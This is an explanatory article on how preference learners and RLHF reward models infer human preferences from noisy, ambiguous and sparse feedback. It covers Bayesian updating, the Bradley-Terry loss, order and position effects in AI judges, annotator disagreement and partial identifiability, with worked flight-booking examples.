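# How learners infer human preferences from sparse, ambiguous feedback, and whether early examples anchor later judgements

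## What a preference learner sees and what it has to guess

Preference learning means inferring what someone wants from their feedback, such as the options they choose, the ratings they leave or the corrections they make. The learner can be a person, a statistical model or an AI system. For example, a flight-booking assistant sees a traveller pick one of a few flights, then pick again another day. Nobody tells the assistant whether price or travel time matters to this traveller, so it has to infer that from the picks well enough to recommend the right flight next time.

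Researchers have built several versions of this task. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) paired up online workers, gave one worker in each pair a hidden set of preferences over flights, and had the other book that worker's flights. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) replaced the human traveller with a simulated one and cut the task to five rounds of three flights, small enough for a computer to calculate the ideal inference exactly. An example with two features and two flights is enough to show how that inference works.

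### Weights, scores and beliefs

Preference learners often represent a preference as a set of weights on features. A flight's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights, and the traveller is more likely to choose flights with higher scores. In this example, price is in hundreds of dollars, travel time is in hours, and there are only two candidate preferences. Under the price preference, the weights are −1 on price and 0 on travel time, so every extra $100 lowers a flight's score by one point and travel time has no effect. Under the time preference, the weights are 0 on price and −1 on travel time. The traveller compares flight A ($200, 8 hours) with flight B ($400, 6 hours). Under the price preference, A scores −2 and B scores −4. Under the time preference, A scores −8 and B scores −6.

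What the assistant believes before it sees a choice is the prior, say 50% for each candidate. The likelihood is the probability of the observed choice if a given candidate were the true one. The belief afterwards is the posterior, and Bayes' rule gives it: multiply each candidate's prior by its likelihood, then rescale so that the results sum to one. With $\theta$ for a candidate preference and $d$ for a piece of feedback,

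$$P(\theta \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(d \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}.$$

The posterior then serves as the prior for the next choice.

To get a likelihood, the learner needs an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The ideal learner of Qiu and colleagues, the Bayesian Assistant, checks only whether a candidate preference is compatible with the flight the traveller took. Work on comparisons commonly uses a softer rule, the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

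$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

A two-point gap in scores gives an 88% chance that the person picks the higher-scoring option, and no gap gives 50%. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) multiplies the scores by a number $\beta$ that represents how reliably the person picks the better option. As $\beta$ grows, the chance of a mistake approaches zero and each choice approaches a hard constraint on what the preference can be.

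In *Lecture 2* of his course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert presents the Bradley-Terry model as a useful approximation that worked early on and remained in use. But if someone tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce their choices. Fang and colleagues illustrate this limitation with rock-paper-scissors.

The traveller takes flight A. That choice has a probability of 88% under the price preference and 12% under the time preference, so an assistant that started at 50% on price now puts 88% on it. The result also depends on the starting point. If an assistant began 80% sure of the price preference and then saw the traveller take flight B, it would still put 35% on price. Language models have similar priors. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* notes that, without specific training, they often assume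 everyone wants the cheapest option.

Ratings fit the same scheme. If the traveller gives flight A four stars out of five, the learner needs the probability of four stars under each candidate preference, which requires an assumption about how this traveller uses stars. A comparison doesn't require that assumption, but it also doesn't show whether either flight was any good. Lambert makes the same point about chatbots in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, where he notes that the preferred response is often only better than the alternative on screen. He describes graded comparisons, one-to-five ratings and thumbs up or down as ways to collect feedback, and says it is common to train on the comparisons and keep ratings as side information.

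### Noise, ambiguity and sparsity

Several unrelated problems can keep feedback from identifying a preference, and people often confuse them. The table shows what the assistant infers from single choices, starting each time from a 50% prior.

| The traveller takes | The alternative | Probability under the price preference | Probability under the time preference | Belief in the price preference afterwards |
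|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200, 8 hours | $400, 6 hours | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| $400, 6 hours | $200, 8 hours | 12% | 88% | 12% |
| $200, 6 hours | $400, 8 hours | 88% | 88% | 50% |

Noisy feedback sometimes contradicts the person's own preference. If a traveller who cares only about price taps the wrong row and books the $400 flight, the assistant's belief in the price preference drops to 12%. More choices can correct this error. Each choice between a cheap slow flight and an expensive fast one multiplies the odds by about 7.4 for or against the price preference, so two ordinary choices and one slip leave the belief at 88%, the same as after a single ordinary choice. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) makes some choices random in the five-round flight task. The ideal learner's belief mostly recovers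 by the fifth round after one random choice, but stays uncertain after three.

If the likelihood leaves no room for noise, a single mistaken choice can permanently rule out the true preference. This may partly explain the results when Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people to state their preferences over flight features and then choose flights. All the models did substantially worse on these people than on simulated travellers, and the language models trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant overtook it. Qiu and colleagues attribute the general drop to choices that did not match the stated preferences. But such mismatches aren't necessarily mistakes. People can also misdescribe their preferences or weigh features in a way that no weighted sum captures, and all of these look like noise to the learner.

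Ambiguous feedback is feedback that two or more candidate preferences explain equally well, or nearly so. In the last row of the table, the traveller takes a flight that was both cheaper and faster. That choice is equally sensible under both preferences, so belief stays at 50%, and a thousand more choices like it would leave it there. Jeon and colleagues give a robot example, in which a person compares two paths across a room with a rug. Both paths reach the goal, so the comparison is evidence about the rug but not about how much the goal matters. Stanford's *Glossary* for an online textbook on preference learning calls the general phenomenon the Rashomon effect, in which different sets of scores may fit identical comparisons.

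A person's wording can help a learner infer preferences that the choice alone doesn't reveal. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a traveller asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also expensive. From the flight alone, a model would guess that the traveller likes expensive JetBlue flights. But the traveller mentioned the airline and not the price, which suggests that the airline mattered more and leaves their price preference uncertain. A model that used wording in this way was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated language only as a description of the desired action.

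Feedback is sparse when there is too little of it to single out one preference without prior assumptions. Sparsity is hardly a problem with two candidate preferences, where three choices of the cheap, slow flight over the expensive, fast one raise the assistant's confidence to 99.8%. But Qiu and colleagues give each of four features five possible levels, from a strong preference for low values to a strong preference for high ones. They use 624 of the 625 combinations, presumably leaving out the traveller who has no preference about any feature. Three choices among three flights have only 27 possible outcomes, so even if the traveller never makes a mistake, at least one outcome must fit 24 or more of the 624 preferences. Lambert raises the same concern about the preference data behind chatbots, which is sparse relative to the complexity of what it has to represent.

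Noise, ambiguity and sparsity need different remedies. Asking the same question again reduces noise but doesn't resolve ambiguity, which needs a different question, one that makes the person choose between a lower price and less time. Sparsity needs more such questions, or a prior that supplies some of the missing information.

### Where preference learners are in use

The best-known case is the reward model, a trained model that gives each option or response a score meant to match human preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chatbots, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model to make the observed comparisons as probable as possible, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. Lambert describes the usual reward model as a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number.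 It computes the score from the text, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared. An assistant can personalize within a conversation without retraining, because the text it processes before recommending the next flight includes the traveller's earlier choices. Robots can learn from comparisons, demonstrations, a push on the arm or a press of the off switch. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as choices from a set of alternatives, some of them implicit, such as letting the robot carry on instead of switching it off.

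### What an early example settles and what it may distort

Suppose the assistant first sees the traveller choose a cheap, slow flight over an expensive, fast one. This example is informative, meaning that it is much more likely under some candidate preferences than others, and that difference should move the assistant's belief from 50% to 88%. A learner that updates exactly gives the example the same weight whether it comes first or last.

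An early example may also change how the learner interprets later ones. If the traveller next chooses a flight that is both cheaper and faster than the alternative, the learner's belief that the traveller prefers low prices should stay at 88%, because a preference for speed would explain the choice equally well. But a learner that already favours the price explanation might focus on the low fare, count the choice as more evidence for that explanation, and raise its belief to 98%. If the first choice had pointed to travel time, the learner would have counted the same flight as evidence of a preference for speed.

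An order effect is a change in the final judgement when the same feedback arrives in another sequence. In a primacy effect the earliest feedback counts for more, in a recency effect the latest. Anchoring is a primacy effect in which an early example or value pulls later judgements towards it more than the evidence warrants. (Psychologists also use the word for the pull of an arbitrary number that carries no evidence at all.)

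The words "more than the evidence warrants" are needed because early evidence should influence later beliefs. Two assistants that see different first examples and end up with different beliefs may both be right, since they had different evidence. The proper test presents the same feedback in different orders, because exact Bayesian updating reaches the same final belief whatever the order. Tsvilodub and colleagues use one test set that reorders the first four rounds and separate sets that add noise, so that sensitivity to order is not mistaken for difficulty with noisy data.

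Without such a test, it is easy to mistake a lack of improvement for anchoring. Qiu and colleagues found that off-the-shelf language models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, often stopped improving after the first round. The models may have been stuck on the traveller's first choice, but a model that made almost no use of the feedback would show much the same plateau.

All this also assumes that the traveller's preference stays the same. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that preferences drift during and after labelling. If the traveller has just started a job with less free time, it makes sense for a learner to give the latest choices more weight, though doing so would still produce a recency effect.

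### The order of comparisons and the position of options

"Order" can also mean the order of the options within a single comparison. An option position effect is a tendency to favour whichever option is shown first, or whichever is shown second. Much of the evidence comes from AI judges, which are language models that compare two responses in place of a person. A judge with this tendency can reverse its verdict when the two responses swap places. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the effect is strongest when the responses are close in quality.

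The direction of position bias varies, even for one model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, a margin that chance could easily produce. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports the opposite bias for GPT-4o-mini on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, where 329 of its verdicts depended on position and 273 of those favoured the second summary. Claude-Haiku-4.5 had 908 position-dependent verdicts, of which 794 favoured the second summary and one favoured the first, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no bias towards either position overall. Twenty-nine questions is a small sample, but GPT-4o-mini's reversal suggests that the task or the prompt matters as well as the model.

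*The Coin Flip Judge?* calls its result for GPT-4o-mini a primacy effect, but the result concerns the position of options within a pair, whereas the order effects defined above come from earlier comparisons. *DIAL* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry model can include a term for display order, much as sports statisticians add one for home advantage. The model can then separate a preference for the first flight on the screen from a preference for cheap flights. This term would not correct an order effect across comparisons, which depends on which feedback came earlier.

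## How reward models turn noisy comparisons and ratings into scores

Fitting a reward model uses the Bradley-Terry model in reverse, to infer scores from observed choices. It reaches those scores through many small corrections, and a single correction is short enough to work through by hand.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

Each training example is a pair of options with a label that records which one the person chose. The loss for that example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to the choice:

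$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The loss is 0.13 if the scores gave the choice an 88% chance, 0.69 if they gave it 50%, and 2.13 if they gave it 12%. Developers add up the losses over all examples and adjust the model to reduce the total. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares several methods that all minimize this loss and differ only in how they calculate the probability of a choice.

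Suppose a reward model scores flights with one weight on price, in hundreds of dollars, and one on travel time, in hours. The weights can be any numbers, and both start at zero. The traveller takes flight A ($200, 8 hours) over flight B ($400, 6 hours). Both flights score zero, so the model gives this choice a probability $p$ of 50%. A gradient step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, by adding

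$$\eta\,(1 - p)\,(\mathbf{x}_{\text{chosen}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{rejected}}),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is a flight's list of features and $\eta$ is a step size that the developer picks, here 0.1. Flight A is $200 cheaper and two hours longer, so the step is 0.1 × 0.5 × (−2, +2), or −0.1 on price and +0.1 on time. Flight A now scores 0.6 and flight B 0.2, which raises the predicted chance of choosing A from 50% to 60%.

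The weight on travel time is now positive, as if the traveller enjoyed long flights. One comparison can't show whether A won because it was cheap or because it was slow, so the step changes both weights by the same amount. Next the traveller takes a $200, 6-hour flight over a $400, 8-hour one. The current weights score these two flights equally, so the step lowers each weight by 0.1, to −0.2 on price and 0 on time. This choice is informative here, though it wasn't with only two candidate preferences, because this model also allows for travellers who like long flights and the choice is evidence that this traveller doesn't.

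The factor $1-p$ explains why surprising labels move the scores most. Suppose the model already puts A two points ahead of B. The factor is 0.12 if the traveller takes A and 0.88 if the traveller takes B, so the step is 7.4 times as large for B. At a five-point gap, the surprising choice has about 150 times the effect of the expected one. This helps the model correct its mistakes, but it also means that an accidental choice of the wrong option in an easy comparison moves the scores more than a correct label on the same pair. Because $1-p$ never exceeds 1, this effect is limited. A model that fits star ratings by minimizing squared error has no such limit, and a rating's effect grows in proportion to its distance from the model's prediction.

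A real reward model replaces the two weights with the parameters of a neural network, which also lets it cope with having so few comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with public leaderboards that rank chatbots by Bradley-Terry scores. One leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 chatbots, so each chatbot took part in about 26,000. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses give $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of $N \log N$.

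Reward models compute scores from features, so a comparison between two flights also changes the scores of every other flight with similar prices and times. Statisticians were already doing this with Bradley-Terry models in 1973. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network fitted this way approaches the true scores, up to an added constant, as the number of comparisons grows. Their proof assumes that the true score is a smooth function of the features the network receives. The network cannot learn to distinguish two responses that differ only in ways the features leave out, however many comparisons it is trained on.

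### Why inconsistent choices show how strong a preference is

Suppose the same traveller chooses between flights A and B a hundred times and takes A 70 times. Each choice of A raises the gap between the scores by $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's predicted probability of A, and each choice of B lowers it by $p$. These changes cancel when $70(1-p) = 30p$, which gives $p$ = 70% and a gap of 0.85 points. If the traveller had taken A 88 times, the gap would have settled at 2 points, because the 12 choices of B would have stopped it from growing further. If the traveller had always taken A, no choice would have lowered the gap, and it would have kept growing for as long as training continued unless the developer added a penalty on large scores.

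A reward model can estimate how far apart two options are from how often people contradict their usual ranking. Suppose a traveller chooses flight A over flight B 60% of the time and B over flight C 95% of the time. The fitted gaps are 0.4 and 2.9 points, so B is nearly as good as A and far better than C. If the traveller never made an error, the choices would show only that A beats B and B beats C. That order is enough to pick the best flight from a list, but not to decide whether to keep a confirmed seat on B or give it up for an even chance of A or C.

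Knox and colleagues prove this with a similar gamble. A safe action always earns 0. A risky action is equally likely to win or lose, and losing earns −10. The risky action is better than the safe one if winning earns 11, for an average of +0.5, but worse if winning earns 9, for an average of −0.5. In both cases, a person who judges outcomes by their reward and never errs will rank winning above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above losing, so no amount of such data would be enough to determine which action to take.

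Noise in people's choices helps show how strong a preference is only if they contradict the ranking often enough to measure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone would choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if winning had a reward of 11, and about once in 8,000 if it had a reward of 9. Very few datasets are large enough to distinguish those rates. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing options that are fairly close in quality, because their error bounds get worse as probabilities approach 0 or 1.

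Inferring distances from errors also depends on why people contradict themselves. Suppose a traveller chooses perfectly except that one tap in five is random. This traveller goes against the ranking 10% of the time whether the fares differ by $5 or by $500, so a reward model fitted to either pair alone would assign the same gap of 2.2 points. Random taps like these could make the estimated distances meaningless. The shape of the noise also matters, though the difference is modest in the example above. The step from B to C is 7.3 times the step from A to B under Bradley-Terry, and 6.5 times under the Thurstone model, an older alternative that replaces the logistic curve with a bell-shaped error.

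### Ratings, comparisons and finer labels

Ratings seem to show directly how much better one option is than another, but they also reflect things unrelated to the options. During an airport strike, the traveller might rate every flight a star lower than usual. If fares are also higher that week, a model fitted to the raw ratings will attribute part of the drop to price and overestimate how much the traveller cares about it. Subtracting one rating from another within the same week removes the effect of the strike.

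Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse this trade-off for datasets where each prompt has several responses, each with a numerical rating. One method fits the ratings, and the other fits the differences between ratings under the same prompt. Both use the same ratings, so the analysis separates the effect of pairing from the loss of detail that comes with yes-or-no labels. The analysis assumes that the average rating is the sum of one part that depends on the response and another that depends only on the prompt. When the learner picks from a finite list of candidate score functions, the error bound for fitting ratings contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data, because the candidates can't represent some prompt effects. The bound for fitting differences has no such term.

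For linear scores like those in the flight example, neither method is always more accurate. If every search returns flights at nearly the same fare, the differences within a search contain almost no information about price. Ratings compared across searches contain much more, so the pointwise method can be more accurate if the prompt effects are small. Lee and colleagues point out that earlier experiments were also mixed. Training on pairs worked better than fitting the values directly in one study of mathematical reasoning, while neither approach was consistently better on Atari games.

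Developers usually compare responses to the same prompt, which cancels prompt effects but gives the model no evidence on whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in this restriction and argue for comparing responses across prompts as well. That would put all the scores on a common scale, but it would also bring any prompt effects back into the data.

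Graded comparisons sit between ratings and plain choices. The annotator still compares two responses but can call one "slightly better" or declare a tie. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn each answer into a number $z$ between 0 and 1 and use the loss

$$-z \log \sigma(s_1 - s_2) - (1 - z) \log \sigma(s_2 - s_1).$$

With $z = 1$ or $z = 0$, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. With $z = 0.75$, the gradient on the score gap is zero when the model predicts a 75% chance that the first response is preferred. With a tie, $z = 0.5$, it is zero when the scores are equal. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the first response. Their theory assumes that the mean of $z$ for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response.

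Finer labels help by reducing variance. If 75% of people prefer the first response, a yes-or-no label from a random person is 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.19. If ties are allowed and the label is 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, the mean is still 0.75 but the variance falls to 0.06. Both kinds of label lead to the same scores with unlimited data, but Liu and colleagues prove that when data is limited, finer labels reduce a standard measure of how easily a model can fit random noise.

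They tested this by training two small language models as reward models on the same pairs, labelled at different levels of detail. The table shows the share of pairs that each model ranked correctly, averaged over five training runs. The held-out pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, and RewardBench is a separate benchmark for reward models.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B, held-out pairs | Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2 2B, held-out pairs | Gemma 2 2B, RewardBench |
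|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain on RewardBench comes from adding a tie option, and there is hardly any gain on held-out pairs. But Liu and colleagues generated these labels from the scores of a much larger reward model, not from human judgements, and their method guaranteed that the labels would be right on average. Real annotators may use "slightly better" for anything from a 55% to a 90% majority, and the experiment can't show how much of the benefit would remain if they did. Developers don't always use the extra detail even when they pay for it. According to Liu and colleagues, the Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference, merged the top two and discarded the rest.

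### Demonstrations and corrections as choices

A traveller can also give feedback by booking a flight without any help, or by changing a booking that the assistant proposed. In the reward-rational choice framework of Jeon and colleagues, the probability of feedback $c$ depends on the set $C$ of things the person could have done:

$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta\, s_\theta(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, s_\theta(\psi(c'))}}.$$

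Here $\psi$ translates the feedback into the behaviour it implies, $s_\theta$ scores that behaviour under candidate preference $\theta$, and $\beta$ is again the person's reliability. If $C$ contains two flights and $\beta$ is 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. For a demonstration, $C$ contains everything the person could have demonstrated, such as all the flights on sale. For a push on a robot's arm, $C$ contains the possible pushes and the option of not touching the robot, and $\psi$ maps each push to the path the arm would then follow. Every kind of feedback yields a likelihood for the same candidate preferences, so a learner can combine a booking, a correction and a comparison in one estimate by multiplying their likelihoods.

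Nobody records the alternatives a person considered, which makes the choice hard to interpret. Suppose the traveller books flight A ($200, 8 hours) without the assistant's help. If B ($400, 6 hours) was the only alternative, an assistant that started at 50% should now be 88% confident in the price preference, as before. But suppose the traveller also saw a $150 flight that took 14 hours. Someone who cared only about price would probably have taken it, so the booking is weaker evidence and the assistant should be only 75% confident. An assistant that leaves the $150 flight out of $C$ will be overconfident, and more data of the same kind will make it more so.

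### What unclear labels cost

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, tested what happens when many training labels are close to coin flips. They invented a reward function over situations with ten numerical features and two possible actions, then simulated 16,384 training comparisons. For a share of the comparisons, rising in steps from 10% to 80%, they replaced the true probability of preferring the first action with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6. They trained a small neural network on these comparisons and measured its regret on clean test data, which is the average reward lost by taking the action the network scores highest instead of the one that is truly best.

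As the share of replaced probabilities rose, regret increased and varied more between runs. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated choices with the Thurstone model and when they tried two other reward functions. They call the replaced labels ambiguous, but by the definitions used for the flight example, the labels are closer to noise because they contradict the true preference about half the time, even when that preference is strong.

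Random labels make a reward model less accurate even though they favour neither side on average. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, and 80% of the labels are replaced by coin flips. A then wins 58% of the comparisons, and the fitted gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.3. The order is still right, but distinguishing 58% from an even split takes at least 25 times as many comparisons as distinguishing 90% from an even split. With a fixed amount of data, the network therefore gets more of the orderings wrong.

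Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on regret that depends on how often the best option wins by a clear margin. Up to a constant, the regret is at most the squared error of the scores raised to the power $1/(3-2\alpha)$. Here $\alpha$ ranges from 0, where there is no guarantee of clear margins, towards 1, where the best option is almost always a clear favourite. For a squared error of 0.001, and ignoring the constant, the bound is 0.1 at $\alpha = 0$ and approaches 0.001 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Clear margins help because a small error in the scores changes the decision only if the gap between the two best options is smaller than the error.

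Luo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous comparisons, whereas Liu and colleagues recommend keeping ties. The two experiments differ in where the near-even labels came from. Luo and colleagues replaced probabilities without regard to the true rewards, so their near-even labels were misleading for pairs whose rewards were far apart. Liu and colleagues took ties from a model that scored the two responses, so a tie usually meant that the scores were close. Even then, when half the training pairs were ties, Gemma's accuracy rose from 93.6% to 95.3% on held-out pairs but slipped from 83.2% to 82.8% on RewardBench. Training only on ties failed completely, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score. A developer deciding whether to drop a split vote can't tell from the label alone whether the annotators found the responses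 equally good or weren't paying attention.

### When people don't choose the way the model assumes

So far the loss has assumed that people compare options by their scores. For a robot or a game-playing agent, the options are often short clips of behaviour, and the usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead judge how good the decisions in the clip were. Their alternative uses the clip's regret, which in a world without chance events is

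$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{rewards in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big),$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that an ideal agent would collect from that point onwards.

Suppose a delivery vehicle loses one point per step and starts five steps from its goal, so $V^*$ at the start is −5. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and a second shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time. If they do, a learner that assumes summed rewards can fit their choices only by giving steps towards the goal a higher reward than steps away from it, although every step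 loses one point.

Knox and colleagues collected choices between clips from a grid-based delivery game from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform. The regret model predicted those choices better than summed rewards did, and the reward functions learned with it tended to produce better-performing agents. They also prove that, under the summed-reward model, even unlimited data cannot always distinguish between reward functions that lead to different best behaviour. A weakness of the regret model is its assumption that people can recognize good decisions, which is much less plausible for an expert's move in Go than for a vehicle on a small grid.

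Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, try to change how people answer instead of changing the preference model. In one experiment they displayed each clip's regret or summed reward next to it, in another they trained people to choose by one of these quantities, and in a third they changed only the wording of the question. Displaying the numbers and training people both brought choices close to the target model. But displaying the numbers requires already knowing the reward function, so it can only test what is possible. Training was less reliable when people had to apply it to a new game, where they did not conform to one of the models at all, possibly because of fatigue. Changing the question had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

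These results can help people design annotation tasks, but they are also a warning about existing data. If rewording a question can change which clip people pick while the game's rewards stay fixed, part of what a reward model learns comes from the questionnaire. The choice between summed reward and regret currently matters less for chatbots because, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, most training treats a whole response as a single decision, and the two models are then largely the same. The choice would matter more for feedback on long conversations or on agents that take many steps.

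### When annotators disagree

A reward model for a chatbot usually learns from many annotators at once, which changes what a 70% preference means. Sun and colleagues spell out one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each response has a fixed true score, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and each annotator then picks the higher total without error. If the differences between these biases follow a logistic curve, the formula holds exactly. Nobody wavers in this account, and 70% means that 70% of annotators prefer the first response. (Some annotators may also lack a stable preference, which this account leaves out.)

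The assumption fails when the disagreement is structured, such as when some people care about price and others about time. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) study this as a problem of hidden context, which is information that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. For example, travellers might compare three flights, A ($200, 9 hours), B ($300, 6 hours) and C ($400, 7 hours). Sixty percent of them care only about price and rank the flights A, B, C. The other 40% care only about time and rank them B, C, A. Nobody makes a mistake, and the dataset contains every pair equally often.

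Flight A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of B and C, and B always beats C. A majority prefers A to either alternative, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled data gives B the highest score and predicts that 58% of travellers will choose B over A. At the best fit, the upward and downward gradient updates to each flight's score cancel, so its predicted number of wins equals its actual number. When every pair is equally common, a flight with more predicted wins must have a higher score. B wins 70% of all its comparisons, A wins 60% and C wins 20%. The scores therefore rank the flights in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their total wins in pairwise contests.

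B is a reasonable single recommendation for everybody, since no traveller ranks it last, but scoring it above A wrongly predicts which of the two the next traveller will pick. The ranking also depends on which comparisons the developer collected. Without flight C, A would score higher than B. More data can't fix this, because the model fits one set of weights to a population that has two. A learner could instead estimate separate weights for each traveller or group, but each estimate would use fewer comparisons.

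### Whether the scores need the Bradley-Terry model

Sun and colleagues argue that reward modelling doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. If a developer uses the scores only to pick the best of several responses, any scores that put the responses in the right order are sufficient. They call this requirement order consistency and show that the Bradley-Terry loss is one way to meet it. Another is to train an ordinary binary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, and to use its output as the score. This doesn't require a model built to process pairs. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 training runs, covering six language models and six levels of annotation noise, and present the classifier as an effective and more flexible alternative.

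The classifier learns how often an option wins, without accounting for how good the other options were. If a good flight is compared only with excellent ones, it will have a low win rate, and the classifier may score it below a mediocre flight that was compared with terrible ones. The Bradley-Terry loss takes the other option's score into account. The difference matters much less when options are paired at random, and both methods produce the same order in the example with three flights and two groups of travellers.

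The argument from order consistency also covers only some uses of the scores. Chatbot training usually rewards high scores while penalizing departures from the original model. Liu and colleagues give the standard solution to this problem, in which the trained model's probability for a response is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{original}} \times e^{r/\lambda},$$

where $r$ is the score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Take two responses that the original model produced equally often, and set $\lambda$ to 1. A gap of one point makes the better response 73% of the output from this pair, and a gap of three points makes it 95%. Both sets of scores have the same order, but they train different chatbots. The size of the gaps also matters for gambles like the one that Knox and colleagues describe, and for an assistant that must weigh a $100 saving against an extra hour in the air. For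 these uses a correct ranking isn't enough, and the developer has to rely on some assumption about how people's errors relate to the strength of their preferences.

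## Why sparse feedback fits several preferences, and what prior knowledge settles

Different preferences can fit the same feedback equally well, even when people's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. More feedback of the same kind would remove some of this ambiguity, but no amount would remove all of it. A learner needs a different kind of feedback or prior knowledge to resolve the rest.

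### What unlimited feedback leaves open

A reward function is only partially identifiable if other reward functions would produce the same feedback, however much feedback is collected. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that people can do the same thing for different reasons, so their behaviour doesn't always reveal why they did it.

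*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much of the reward function each common kind of feedback leaves undetermined. It treats each kind as a function $f$ that maps a reward function to the data a learner would eventually collect. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of that feedback can separate $R_1$ from $R_2$. The paper then lists the changes to a reward function that leave the data the same.

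One such change is potential shaping. It gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Take the delivery vehicle that loses one point per step, ignore discounting, and let the potential be minus the number of steps left to the goal. A step towards the goal now earns 0 and a step away earns −2. Along a complete trip the potentials cancel except at the two ends, so every trip from a start five steps away gains exactly five points. The direct trip goes from −5 to 0, and a trip with one wrong step goes from −7 to −2. Comparisons between complete trips from that start can't separate the two reward functions, although one charges for every step and the other only for wrong turns.

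Short clips can distinguish a reward that includes a penalty for wrong turns from one that doesn't, because two steps towards the goal score higher than two steps away only under the penalty. If people judge clips by regret, as Knox and colleagues argue, a learner that assumes they judge by summed reward would wrongly infer the penalty. The mistake would do no harm here, because the direct route is best with or without it.

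Another change, which Skalse and colleagues call $S'$-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same. Suppose a traveller keeps booking a trip with a tight connection, which works out half the time, over a direct flight that scores 0. Making the connection might score 4 and missing it −2, or making it might score −3 and missing it 5. The average is 1 in both cases, so the bookings fit both, even though in the second case the traveller wants to miss the connection. Comparisons between finished trips would distinguish the two cases.

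| Feedback, in unlimited amounts | What it leaves open | Enough to find the best behaviour in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of clips, with Bradley-Terry errors | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Comparisons of complete trips, with Bradley-Terry errors | Potential shaping, if all starts have the same potential, and rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
| The full behaviour of an expert whose errors are rarer when they cost more | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
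| The full behaviour of a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
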